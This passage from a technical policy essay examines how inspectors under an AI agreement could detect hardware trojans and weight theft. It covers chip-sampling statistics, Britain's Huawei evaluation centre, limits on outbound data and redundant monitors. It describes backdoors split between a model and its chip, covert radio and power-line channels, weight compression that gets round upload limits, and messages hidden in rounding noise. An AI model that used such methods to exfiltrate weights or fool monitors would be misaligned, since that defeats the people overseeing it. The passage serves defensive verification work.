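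Other recent studies involve AI hardware, but not the kind that trains large models. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a trojan that leaks model weights from wireless devices with AI accelerators, using the transmitter these devices already have. An accelerator in a data centre has no such transmitter, so a trojan there would need another way to get the weights out. *FINN-Tro* used a small board carrying a chip whose circuitry can be reconfigured by users, and its trojan did not steal anything.

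*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor divided between a model and the chip that runs it. The model looks clean when tested on other hardware, and the harmful behaviour appears only on the altered chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes a backdoor of this type that added at most about 0.1% to the chip's area, though that estimate is for a 45 nm process, several generations behind current accelerators. Inspectors who send a lab's model to one team and its chips to another could therefore get two clean reports on a compromised system.

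### How many chips to destroy

Even a perfect laboratory can find a trojan only if the sample includes an altered chip. Suppose a lab has N chips, D of them altered, and the inspectors choose n at random to destroy. The chance that they pick at least one altered chip is:

1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. C(N, n) is the number of possible samples, and C(N−D, n) is the number of samples with no altered chips. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a sample misses every altered chip.

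A clean result should also change how suspicious the inspectors are, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(altered | clean) = P(clean | altered) × P(altered) / P(clean)

P(altered) is the inspectors' suspicion before the test, and P(altered | clean) is their suspicion after a clean result. The table applies both formulas to two cases. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab, and assume the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines.

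| | Few altered chips | Many altered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the lab (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Altered chips, if there are any (D) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chips destroyed (n) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of catching at least one | 9.6% | 99.5% |
| Suspicion before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Suspicion after a clean result | 9.1% | 0.06% |

If ten chips have been altered, inspectors who destroy 1,000 have only about a 10% chance of catching one. The sample would be clean 90.4% of the time if the lab's chips had been tampered with, and 100% of the time if they had not. By Bayes' rule, a clean sample lowers the probability of tampering from 10% to 0.904 × 0.1 / (0.904 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9), or about 9.1%. If each chip cost $30,000, the inspectors would have spent $30 million on that reduction of less than one percentage point. To have a 95% chance of catching one of the ten, they would need to destroy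 about 26,000 chips, more than a quarter of the lab's supply.

If a sample of 50 chips shows no tampering, it is very unlikely that 10,000 chips were altered. But the same result is almost no evidence about whether ten were, so any report of a clean sample should state how much tampering the sample could have detected.

### When the laboratory can miss a trojan

Real tests are imperfect, which lowers the chance of detection further. If the laboratory had a 50% chance of recognising each altered chip it examined, the chance of detection would fall to about 5% with ten altered chips and about 92% with 10,000. The second figure is still high because the sample would contain about five altered chips on average, giving the laboratory several chances to notice one.

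That calculation is too optimistic if every altered chip contains the same trojan. A laboratory that cannot distinguish two cells in one chip will probably fail to distinguish them in the next four. It is more realistic to assume a 50% chance that the laboratory can see this type of trojan at all. The chance of detection with 10,000 altered chips is then about 50%, and a clean result reduces a 10% suspicion to about 5.3%. Destroying more chips would hardly change these figures, but a better imaging method might.

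### A few altered chips or every chip

Sampling works poorly against an implant aimed at one lab, but targeting one lab is also inconvenient for the attacker. A factory prints many thousands of chips with the same photomasks, so a change to the masks appears in all of them. To alter only ten chips, the attacker would need a separate set of masks, which is very expensive for an advanced process, or have to make altered copies and swap them in during packaging or shipping. An intelligence service might still do this for the chips that protect a lab's encryption keys.

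Inspectors would ideally examine all of those chips without destroying them. According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray methods that show enough detail have so far required a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, while infrared imaging is not sharp enough. Inspectors might be able to take a few hundred small critical chips to a synchrotron, but hardly 100,000 accelerator chips.

If every chip contains the trojan, inspectors need to destroy only one to get a sample that includes it, but recognising it is hard, especially if it was part of the original design. A trojan in every chip can still target a single lab, because the attacker can choose a trigger that no other customer will encounter. A2's trojan, for example, would do nothing on a computer that never ran the attacker's program.

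Spectre and Meltdown show that a flaw in every chip of a design can go unnoticed for years. Researchers disclosed the two flaws in 2018, and Sahu notes that they affected Intel, AMD and ARM chips in billions of devices. They were accidental side effects of techniques that make processors faster, and some of the affected designs were many years old. Any sample of those processors would have contained the flaws, but even perfect imaging would have shown a chip that matched its design file. Researchers found the flaws by studying how the processors behaved.

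## Extending inspection to suppliers

If tampering happens at a software vendor, a firmware maker or a chip factory, inspectors could visit those places as well as the lab. An inspector at SolarWinds, for example, might have found SUNSPOT. Britain has tried this with one supplier, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and published several years of results.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei had agreed to the centre because the British government was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's phone and broadband networks. The company owned the centre and employed its staff, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products they examined.

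An Oversight Board supervised the centre from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Each year Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The firm did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work or access to its building and computers.

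According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei's headquarters had approved the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source code. In 2018 the centre's 38 staff evaluated 39 products, and NCSC specialists visited Huawei in Shenzhen and Shanghai. Huawei accepted this unusual level of access because it wanted to sell to British networks.

The board's conclusions became less favourable as the centre learned more. Its *1st Annual Report*, on 2014–15, concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", and its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) reached the same conclusion. In 2018, the board's *2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" because the centre's work had exposed problems in how Huawei developed its products. The 2019 report found no material progress on those problems. The next one found limited progress and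 left the level of assurance unchanged, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*.

The board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) praised Huawei for fixing several specific faults but reported "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software during 2020. The next report did not appear. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites the Telegraph's claim that the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, had decided to shelve it.

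The assurance fell in 2018 because of weaknesses the centre had discovered, which were probably already there when the board gave its favourable verdicts. The parties to an agreement on AI security should therefore expect the first reports on a supplier to be too optimistic, even if the inspectors are competent and have the source code.

### Source code that didn't match the product

The centre's staff read source code, but British networks ran compiled programs that Huawei had built in China. The plan had always been for staff in Banbury to compile the code themselves and check that the result was equivalent to Huawei's release, to show that the release came from the code they had read. Reproducible builds make this test possible.

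Eight years after the centre opened, it still couldn't do this for the products in use. Huawei had chosen four products for a trial and managed a repeatable build of one, a broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other versions they didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three by the end of 2018.

The cause was Huawei's build system. Some of its tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some gave different results from the same input. The build machines still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei should rebuild the whole process rather than continue the trial. Huawei announced that it would spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The board called this a budget for "as yet unspecified activities".

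Fortune (2019) wrote that Huawei could not prove that the code it had submitted was the code in its equipment. The board's findings all suggest disorder rather than deceit. But a company that gave inspectors clean source code and shipped something else would also have failed to produce a match, and the centre would have had difficulty telling the two cases apart.

Huawei did improve during 2020, when it supplied eight product builds that met the NCSC's standard. It also promised that all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020 would meet it. Matching is therefore possible even for a large and untidy vendor, though it took Huawei ten years and constant government pressure.

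### What "limited assurance" meant

The NCSC's "limited assurance" was about Britain's ability to manage faulty equipment. The NCSC could offer even this much only because the centre's work had given it a fairly good understanding of the defects in Huawei's equipment, so that in an emergency it could tell Huawei what to fix. It thought products the centre hadn't examined were highly likely to have new problems. The assurance didn't include an estimate of the chance that the equipment contained a backdoor.

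The NCSC said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) went further and claimed that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors. The report could not have confirmed this, because the centre didn't know exactly what code the equipment was running. The centre had also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, including default passwords and basic programming errors, and a deliberate flaw could have been among them.

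A treaty inspectorate should expect its own findings to be treated the same way. If it reports finding no sign of deliberate tampering, the supplier and its government will probably announce that the product is safe.

The centre was also vulnerable to decisions by a government outside the arrangement. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company, including the centre, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. This reduced the centre's output so much that in November 2020 Huawei moved it to a new company, a step the NCSC agreed was the only way to keep it running. In May 2020 the US had tightened its rules again, and the NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some future Huawei products. It advised operators to stop buying them, and in July the British government announced it would remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by 2027.

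### Review centres that the vendor controls

Huawei's later laboratories in Germany and Belgium admitted network operators but not intelligence agencies, according to Fortune. These are the more common kind of review centre, where the company invites visitors on its own terms. The Russian firm Kaspersky opened one in Zurich in 2018. Visitors can read the source code of its main products and compile it to compare the result with the released version, which is more than Huawei could offer.

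The main criticism of these centres is that a short visit cannot cover a product that changes every day. Antivirus software receives constant updates and has deep access to the computer it runs on. The US government banned sales of Kaspersky's software in June 2024, arguing that Russia could compel the company to misuse that access. Reading the code does not answer this objection. That September, Kaspersky's software on many American computers replaced itself with another company's antivirus program, which surprised some owners. The replacement was part of Kaspersky's withdrawal from the market and there is no sign of malice, but it showed how much a vendor can change with one update.

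Banbury was better than this because its staff worked there all year and a government approved the list of products. But in 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice, and the board objected. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested that year. The board was satisfied that the delays did no harm, but a supplier with something to hide could use a similar delay to prepare a clean sample.

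### What an AI agreement would have to open

Banbury dealt with one vendor, mostly with its software. An AI agreement would involve many kinds of supplier, and inspectors would need different things from each.

| Supplier | Main locations | What inspectors would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | United States, China | Design files, bought-in circuit blocks, firmware source code, control of signing keys | These are the company's most valuable secrets |
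| Chip factories | Taiwan | Photomasks to compare with the design, and production records | The factory also holds its other customers' secrets |
| Memory makers | South Korea, United States | Chip designs and factory records | South Korea may not be a party to the agreement |
| Server and firmware makers | Taiwan, United States, China | Source code, build systems and board designs | There are many companies and frequent releases |
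| Makers of optical parts | China, United States | Firmware and board designs | Each state already distrusts the other's products |

Staffing alone would be a problem. If 20 suppliers each needed a team of 38, the size of Banbury's in 2018, the inspectorate would employ 760 specialists. Banbury had trouble finding its 38 because few people had the skills and could also get the clearance. Two states would each want their own experts, which would double the number.

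An agreement between the United States and China would not bind TSMC or SK Hynix. Their governments would have to join or pass laws of their own, and Taiwan is the hardest case because China claims it as its territory. Taiwan would be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most important factories. Inspectors from a third country might be acceptable to both sides, but few people understand advanced chipmaking and have never worked for a company with a stake in the result.

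Export controls would hinder inspection even if everyone involved were willing. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, so letting a Chinese inspector study the design of an advanced accelerator might require a US licence. These controls are meant to stop China from learning how to make such chips, and an inspection thorough enough to find a trojan would teach an expert a good deal about the design.

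Tracing a single part back through its suppliers also means crossing the same borders several times. ChinaTalk's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* traces the supply chain for optical transceivers, which convert data into light and back so it can travel through a data centre's fibre cables. Chinese companies dominate the finished product but rely on Western companies for components in the middle of the chain, and those Western companies rely on basic materials that China controls.

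Inspectors could reduce their work by concentrating on the few parts that can compromise everything else, such as the accelerator's firmware, the BMC and the chips that hold attestation keys. The Banbury building is a useful model because the source code stayed in a place that both Huawei's headquarters and the British government had approved. Under an agreement, each state could host a similar building, where supplier staff would be present and inspectors would be unable to take anything out.

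Britain could offer Huawei access to its market in return for inspection. But Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, so the threat of losing Chinese customers would not persuade it to open its designs. The US government would have to press Nvidia to do so, as part of the agreement.

Rewards for whistleblowers might help more at suppliers than at labs, because someone at the factory may know if a product was altered there. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An agreement could offer similar rewards for evidence of tampering.

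### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

China and the United States, the two states whose suppliers matter most, already suspect each other's products. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for documents but did not describe any flaw found in an H20.

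Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., answered in a blog post within a week, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nothing public contradicts this denial, but outsiders cannot check it without Nvidia's unpublished design files and firmware source code.

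China may have had other reasons to raise the question. It restricted imports of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, and BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists support for domestic chipmakers, security and trade bargaining as possible motives. Some Chinese military suppliers seem to have worried less than the regulator. The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found in procurement records since 2022 that some military-linked buyers had requested Nvidia chips by name in their tenders. These buyers may have considered the risk small, or wanted the chips enough to accept it.

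The H200's shipping route gave China a better reason for concern than anything in the regulator's statement. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the chips came from Taiwan, but the US government required Nvidia to send them through the United States so that it could collect a 25% tariff. This put every chip on American soil before it reached a Chinese lab, which is the kind of access interdiction requires. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the chips.

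### American worries about Chinese parts, and the chip bills

American officials also fear that Chinese companies could use their transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?*. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on new Chinese models. The Chinese embassy objected to "unfair accusations" against its companies. ChinaTalk considers the security argument real but much narrower than the proposed rule.

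Under a different rule, which took effect on 13 October 2026, the FCC refuses approval to devices that contain certain electronic parts from companies on its list of security risks. Mondaq's *FCC Tightens Equipment Rules* (2026) notes that the FCC decided not to extend the rule to software or firmware. A device could therefore comply and still run firmware from a listed company, even though firmware is easier to alter than a circuit. The largest Chinese transceiver makers were not on the list. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that by early November the FCC had used the rule against two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary.

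Congress, meanwhile, has been working on the tracking that the Chinese regulator complained about. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one way to check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

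distance ≤ (speed of light × time) / 2

If a reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 km away, which rules out Shenzhen. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's secret key.

The bill has changed several times. In March 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The version that congressional leaders accepted in early December for the annual defence bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that two other bills would go with it. The AI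 Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict the chipmaking tools that companies in allied countries can sell there. None of the three was law at that point, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

That week Nvidia also announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are, for US government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

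A location check differs from a backdoor because it doesn't need to read a chip's data and customers would know about it. But it makes Nvidia's assurances less useful to China, because a law may one day require a company to add the secret controls it promised not to build. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the tracking feature does nothing except report a location, and its code would come from the company that China suspects.

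So far, both governments have dealt with suspect suppliers mainly by restricting their products. Britain eventually did the same with Huawei, after ten years of inspection. Exclusion is only a partial solution for AI labs, because a Chinese lab that gives up Nvidia loses access to better chips, and an American lab cannot easily replace every Chinese part.

### When the inspectors' own state has something to hide

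Better access to suppliers would not help if the inspectors kept quiet about what they found. The verifying state has at least three reasons to keep quiet. It may have planted the implant itself. An inspection may also reveal flaws that its intelligence service could use against the lab or against other customers of the same supplier. And if it learned about an implant from a spy, reporting the implant could expose the spy.

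Banbury is an example of the second problem. GCHQ's job includes breaking into foreign networks, and its cyber security arm learned of hundreds of flaws in equipment that Huawei sold around the world. There is no public evidence that GCHQ exploited any of them. The arrangement also made secrecy difficult, because the people who found the flaws worked for a Huawei company and reported them to both Huawei and the operators. The board published its reports without a confidential annex, and a Huawei executive had to agree to them. Huawei's engineers in China learned about each flaw before they had fixed it, so the Chinese state could also have had the opportunity to exploit it.

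The effect of silence on a clean report can be estimated with the kind of calculation used for destroyed chips. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab has an implant. Let d be the chance that inspectors find it if it is there, and r the chance that they report it once they have found it. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance of an implant after a clean report is:

0.1 × (1 − d × r) / (0.1 × (1 − d × r) + 0.9)

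| | Inspectors find half of implants | Inspectors find 90% of implants |
|---|---|---|
| They always report | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| They report half the time | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| They never report | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Inspectors who find 90% of implants but report only half of those provide less reassurance than inspectors who find half and report them all. If the implant belongs to the verifying state, r is close to zero, so a more thorough inspection adds almost nothing to the report's value.

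How much this matters depends on who reads the report. The verifying state knows what its inspectors found, so their silence doesn't mislead it. It can still learn whether a third country has got into the lab, which was its main reason for inspecting. The host state should treat a rival's clean report as weak evidence, and as almost no evidence about the rival's own implants. Other countries are in a similar position, but they have no inspectors or records of their own to compare with the report.

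Leaving its own implant in place is risky even for the verifying state, because a third party that discovered the implant might be able to use it to steal the weights. The verifying state would then have helped cause the theft that the agreement was meant to prevent. An intelligence service may accept that risk without telling the officials who negotiated the agreement.

Joint teams would make it harder for inspectors to conceal what they find. If the host's experts took part in every test and both sides received the raw results at the same time, an inspector could not easily hide an altered chip. The agreement could also require the team to report every flaw to the supplier within a fixed number of days and let a third country's specialists repeat some of the tests. A state could still steer its inspectors away from equipment containing its own implant, so the host should choose some of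 the machines and suppliers to be inspected, including products from the verifying state's own companies.

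## Limiting the harm an undetected implant can do

Visiting suppliers and dismantling chips can miss an implant, so a lab can also assume that it already has one and arrange its systems to limit the harm. The implant's owner will usually want it to send out the model weights or falsify the evidence that inspectors rely on. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to steal weights, and running the same check on equipment from unrelated suppliers makes it harder to falsify evidence. Both measures work the same way whoever planted the implant, even if it was the inspectors' own government.

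### A cap on what can leave

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. A one-terabyte weight file would take about 93 days to leave the building over a connection that carries at most one megabit per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that AI models write, gives the principle that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever method they used. An inspector can therefore check the limit without knowing which component is compromised.

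Greenblatt proposed the idea in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, arguing that such a limit might hold even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers that run the model. This only works if the limit comes from equipment the attacker doesn't control, such as a simple, slow device on the only cable out, rather than a setting on a compromised server. An inspector can test the device by trying to send a large file through it. Two such devices from different makers, connected in series, would still enforce the limit if one of them had an implant.

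Thiergart and colleagues build the limit into the layout of the lab. Their draft standard puts the machines that can read the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave it, even for other parts of the same lab, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. This would be inconvenient and might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The only workaround they mention, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites once a day.

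A limit on outgoing data is harder to set for a model that serves the public. Cankaya gives an example in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the example, 200,000 accelerators answer about 17 billion requests a day. If the average answer were two kilobytes long, they would send out about 34 terabytes a day, and a one-terabyte weight file would add only as much data as about 42 minutes of normal traffic.

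Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a lab that uses its best models internally to automate its research, so it can accept a strict limit. For models with outside customers, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, because text generally compresses better than weights. The strongest model could also send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply to the customer.

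At least one leading lab, Anthropic, has started to limit outbound data. It announced the limits on 22 May 2025, among the new protections for its model Claude Opus 4, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls the limits "preliminary" and says they help notice and block unusual traffic. The company expected them to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to take the weights before somebody noticed, which implies that they weren't yet. The new security measures were also aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic reported a side benefit that would interest an inspector, which is that setting the limits required staff to work out where data was leaving the company's systems.

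### Keys, radio signals and memory cards

A thief can shrink the file before sending it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that compressing weights to about one bit per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the model to repair the damage. If the original file used 16 bits per parameter, the 93 days would fall to less than six.

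Many other secrets are small to begin with. The table compares how long an implant would take to send them over a permitted connection and over a hidden radio link a thousand times slower. The sizes are illustrative.

| Secret | Size | At one megabit per second | At one kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 254 years |
| The same file, compressed | 62.5 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 16 years |
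| Research code and notes | 10 megabytes | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | Less than a thousandth of a second | A quarter of a second |

No workable limit on outgoing data will stop an implant from sending out an encryption key. If a lab moves weights between buildings on encrypted disks and a thief copies one on the way, the thief needs only that key to read the weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a partial remedy, which is to encrypt the key so that only the receiving machine can decrypt it. An implant in that machine could still leak the key.

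A limit on how much data can leave doesn't protect research secrets, because a description of how the lab trained its model may fit in a few pages. A rival with enough computing power could use that description to train a similar model. This may be acceptable under an agreement that covers only weights, but the lab will want other protection for its research.

An implant may also avoid the network. Some devices in the NSA's catalog used radio, and data can also leave through a building's power lines. Harack and colleagues note that somebody who measures an AI chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip, even if it encrypts what it is working on. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most important of these channels and recommends shielding, filters and jamming. The aim would be to keep hidden links below a few kilobits per second, since blocking them completely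 is much harder. That limit would protect the weights, as the table shows, but not the keys.

Removable media are a simpler way around a limit on outbound data. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and an employee can carry it out in a pocket. The limit therefore depends on ordinary measures such as searching people at the door, blocking unused sockets and destroying old disks on site. On-site inspectors are good at checking these measures.

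Even if every other route is closed, the 93 days needed to copy the model file over a one-megabit connection may not be long enough to detect an intruder. SUNBURST went unidentified for more than eight months, time enough for an intruder using the whole connection to copy the file two and a half times. But that would have left no capacity for the lab's own work, and somebody would have complained. An intruder who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid notice would need two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

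### The same check on unrelated equipment

To stop an implant from falsifying evidence, inspectors can have several devices do the same job and compare the results. Suppose a lab has to report a hash of all the data that leaves a building. An implant in a single monitor can report any hash the attacker chooses. If three monitors from unrelated suppliers hash the same data, the attacker has to compromise all three and make them report the same false hash at the same time. Wheeler's use of a second compiler to check the first works on the same principle.

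A mismatch doesn't reveal who is to blame. If two monitors disagree, inspectors know only that one is wrong, though a third will usually show which. The cause could be an implant, a programming error or a stray electrical fault, so Cankaya wants both states to agree in advance how to investigate. Otherwise a cheating state could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, or an accidental fault could end the agreement.

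The monitors' chances of being compromised also have to be independent. Suppose each of two monitors has a 10% chance of containing an attacker's implant. If those chances are independent, both will contain one only 1% of the time. But if half of each monitor's risk comes from a part they share, the figure rises to about 5%, and adding a third monitor with the same part hardly lowers it.

Different brand names are weak evidence that two monitors are independent. The AMI flaw affected BMCs in servers from several competing makers. TSMC manufactures chips for most of the leading designers, many of whom also use the same few design tools. An American monitor and a Chinese one could easily run the same open-source library. Inspectors would need to compare the monitors' lists of parts and software, including what their suppliers bought. Researchers can easily test a method of comparing outputs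 without testing whether the devices are independent, as they did with SAFER PATH, a prototype that Cankaya cites. Its designers intended it for processors of different makes but built it with 30 identical ones on a single chip.

If a single device compares the results, it is another shared part, and an implant there can report a match every time. Each state should therefore receive all the results and compare them on its own equipment.

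More monitors make evidence harder to falsify but can make secrets easier to steal, because each one that reads the lab's data might leak it. To protect secrets, a lab should put devices from different suppliers one after the other instead of side by side. Thiergart and colleagues do this for links between sites, where data would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so a spy would have to defeat both. They still aren't sure that long-distance links protected this way would withstand the most capable states.

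AI calculations are hard to compare because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders, so two untampered machines may produce slightly different results. Harack and colleagues warn that a lab could hide messages in digits that look like noise. Cankaya argues that a lab can solve this by recording which chips, weights and software it used, how it divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Another kind of computer can then reproduce the original rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, though the software is not yet efficient.

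### How arms inspectors authenticate their instruments

Nuclear inspectors and their hosts similarly distrust the instruments used in inspections. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, an inspector can measure the radiation it gives off. The host worries that the instrument will record secrets of the warhead's design, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the instrument to indicate a warhead regardless of what is inside. Arms-control specialists use the term "authentication" for the process of reassuring the inspector.

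Engineers from both states can design the instrument together, so that each side knows what every part is for. They then build several identical units and pick one at random to use and another to dismantle. With ten units, a cheat does best by altering five, which gives only a 28% chance that the inspector uses an altered unit and dismantles a clean one. Two states could use the same random selection with instruments they had bought together.

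Using an instrument that does very little also limits the harm. Cankaya describes two such designs for examining warheads. CIVET runs jointly written software on simple hardware and shows the inspector only whether the warhead passed, while TRIS uses custom circuits that perform a single comparison. Harack and colleagues add that developing such equipment takes time. American and Soviet teams cooperated on verification technology during the Cold War, and development of the equipment for checking Soviet missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty began years before the treaty was signed.

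Joint design and random selection of units protect well against tampering between design and measurement. Neither state has to trust the other's factories or couriers, because any altered unit might be chosen to go to the laboratory. The method doesn't protect against a flaw that one side hid in the joint design and the other side's engineers missed.

Dismantling one chip to check another also assumes that the laboratory can recognise an alteration, which is much harder for advanced chips. Harack and colleagues say nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical, so dismantling one reveals little about the other. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

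The method is also harder to apply to a data centre than to a radiation detector. A detector can stay under seal between short measurements, whereas a server runs for years and keeps receiving new parts and software. Each delivery would need spare units for dismantling, at perhaps $30,000 per accelerator. Nvidia and Huawei would be as reluctant to design chips together as to open their design files. The method is more practical for a few dozen small, slow devices at the edge of the data centre, such as those that limit outgoing data.

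### Three designs for untrusted AI hardware

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements apply this lesson to varying degrees. They are mainly meant to show what a lab computed, such as whether it trained a forbidden model, rather than how well it guards its weights. But they have to get reliable evidence from hardware that one side or the other distrusts, and an inspector looking for implants has the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines checks on chips, checks elsewhere in the data centre and information from staff.

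Cankaya's design distrusts chips the most. Each state relies only on processors made and assembled at home. The parts that both states must trust contain no electronics that could hide an implant: they are glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre, devices that let light through in one direction, and shielded enclosures. An inspector can check a splitter with a microscope. The system would work like this:

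1. A splitter copies the data that enters and leaves a group of the lab's servers. One copy goes to a small monitor that the verifying state supplied.
2. The monitor computes hashes of the data and sends out nothing else. The lab keeps the data.
3. Another splitter gives the lab a copy of whatever the monitor sends. The lab computes the same hashes and checks that the monitor has added nothing.
4. The lab's own equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them at times it chooses, which removes any message hidden in the timing or brightness of the light. The monitor gets a copy too, so it can check that the lab hasn't changed the hashes.
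5. Later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random. The lab must supply the matching data to a sealed room on its own premises.
6. Three sets of computers in the room, trusted respectively by the lab, the verifying state and a third party, repeat the lab's calculations. They release a result only if they agree.

The computers in the sealed room can even use untrusted accelerators for the heavy computation, as long as they don't send the accelerators the answer the lab claimed. A tampered accelerator that had the answer could return it instead of computing its own.

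The sealed room poses the greatest danger to the lab because it contains foreign computers that read weights and customers' data. Cankaya accepts small leaks from the main servers but says even a few bits leaked from this room could matter. The room might need only three racks, so the lab could guard it far more closely than a whole data centre.

The Oxford-led report relies more on the security features of commercial chips. The lab's servers would use attestation and confidential computing, which hides a chip's work even from the server's operator. Both features fail if somebody has compromised the chip that holds the keys. Harack and colleagues suggest backing them up with a network monitor, or with two or three that different parties designed independently if no single monitor is acceptable to everyone. Checking would take place in a second data centre on neutral territory, whereas Cankaya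 wants confidential data to stay on the lab's site.

To counter theft, they also suggest that equipment at the edge of the data centre encrypt all outgoing data with two keys, one from each state, so that neither state could read a stolen copy without the other's help. An intercepted file would then be useless to most thieves, as long as the equipment kept both keys safe.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would place the monitor, a small security processor, beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, where it would report on the chip's activity or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that rival states could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could make its own version, and all data would pass through both. If the two processors disagreed,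 the device would lock. The part that compares them would still need an enclosure that everyone trusts, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Aarne and Petrie would also test about one in 1,000 finished devices and image some of those in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. It would almost certainly miss a single altered device, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge may be enough to steal a model.

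All three designs protect better against cheating by the host than against theft. A lab that secretly breaks the rules for months has to escape detection every day, so Cankaya expects random checks to deter it. A thief needs to succeed only once and may not care if the theft is discovered a week later. The outbound limit is more useful than random checks against a thief because it works during the theft.

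### What exists and what is still on paper

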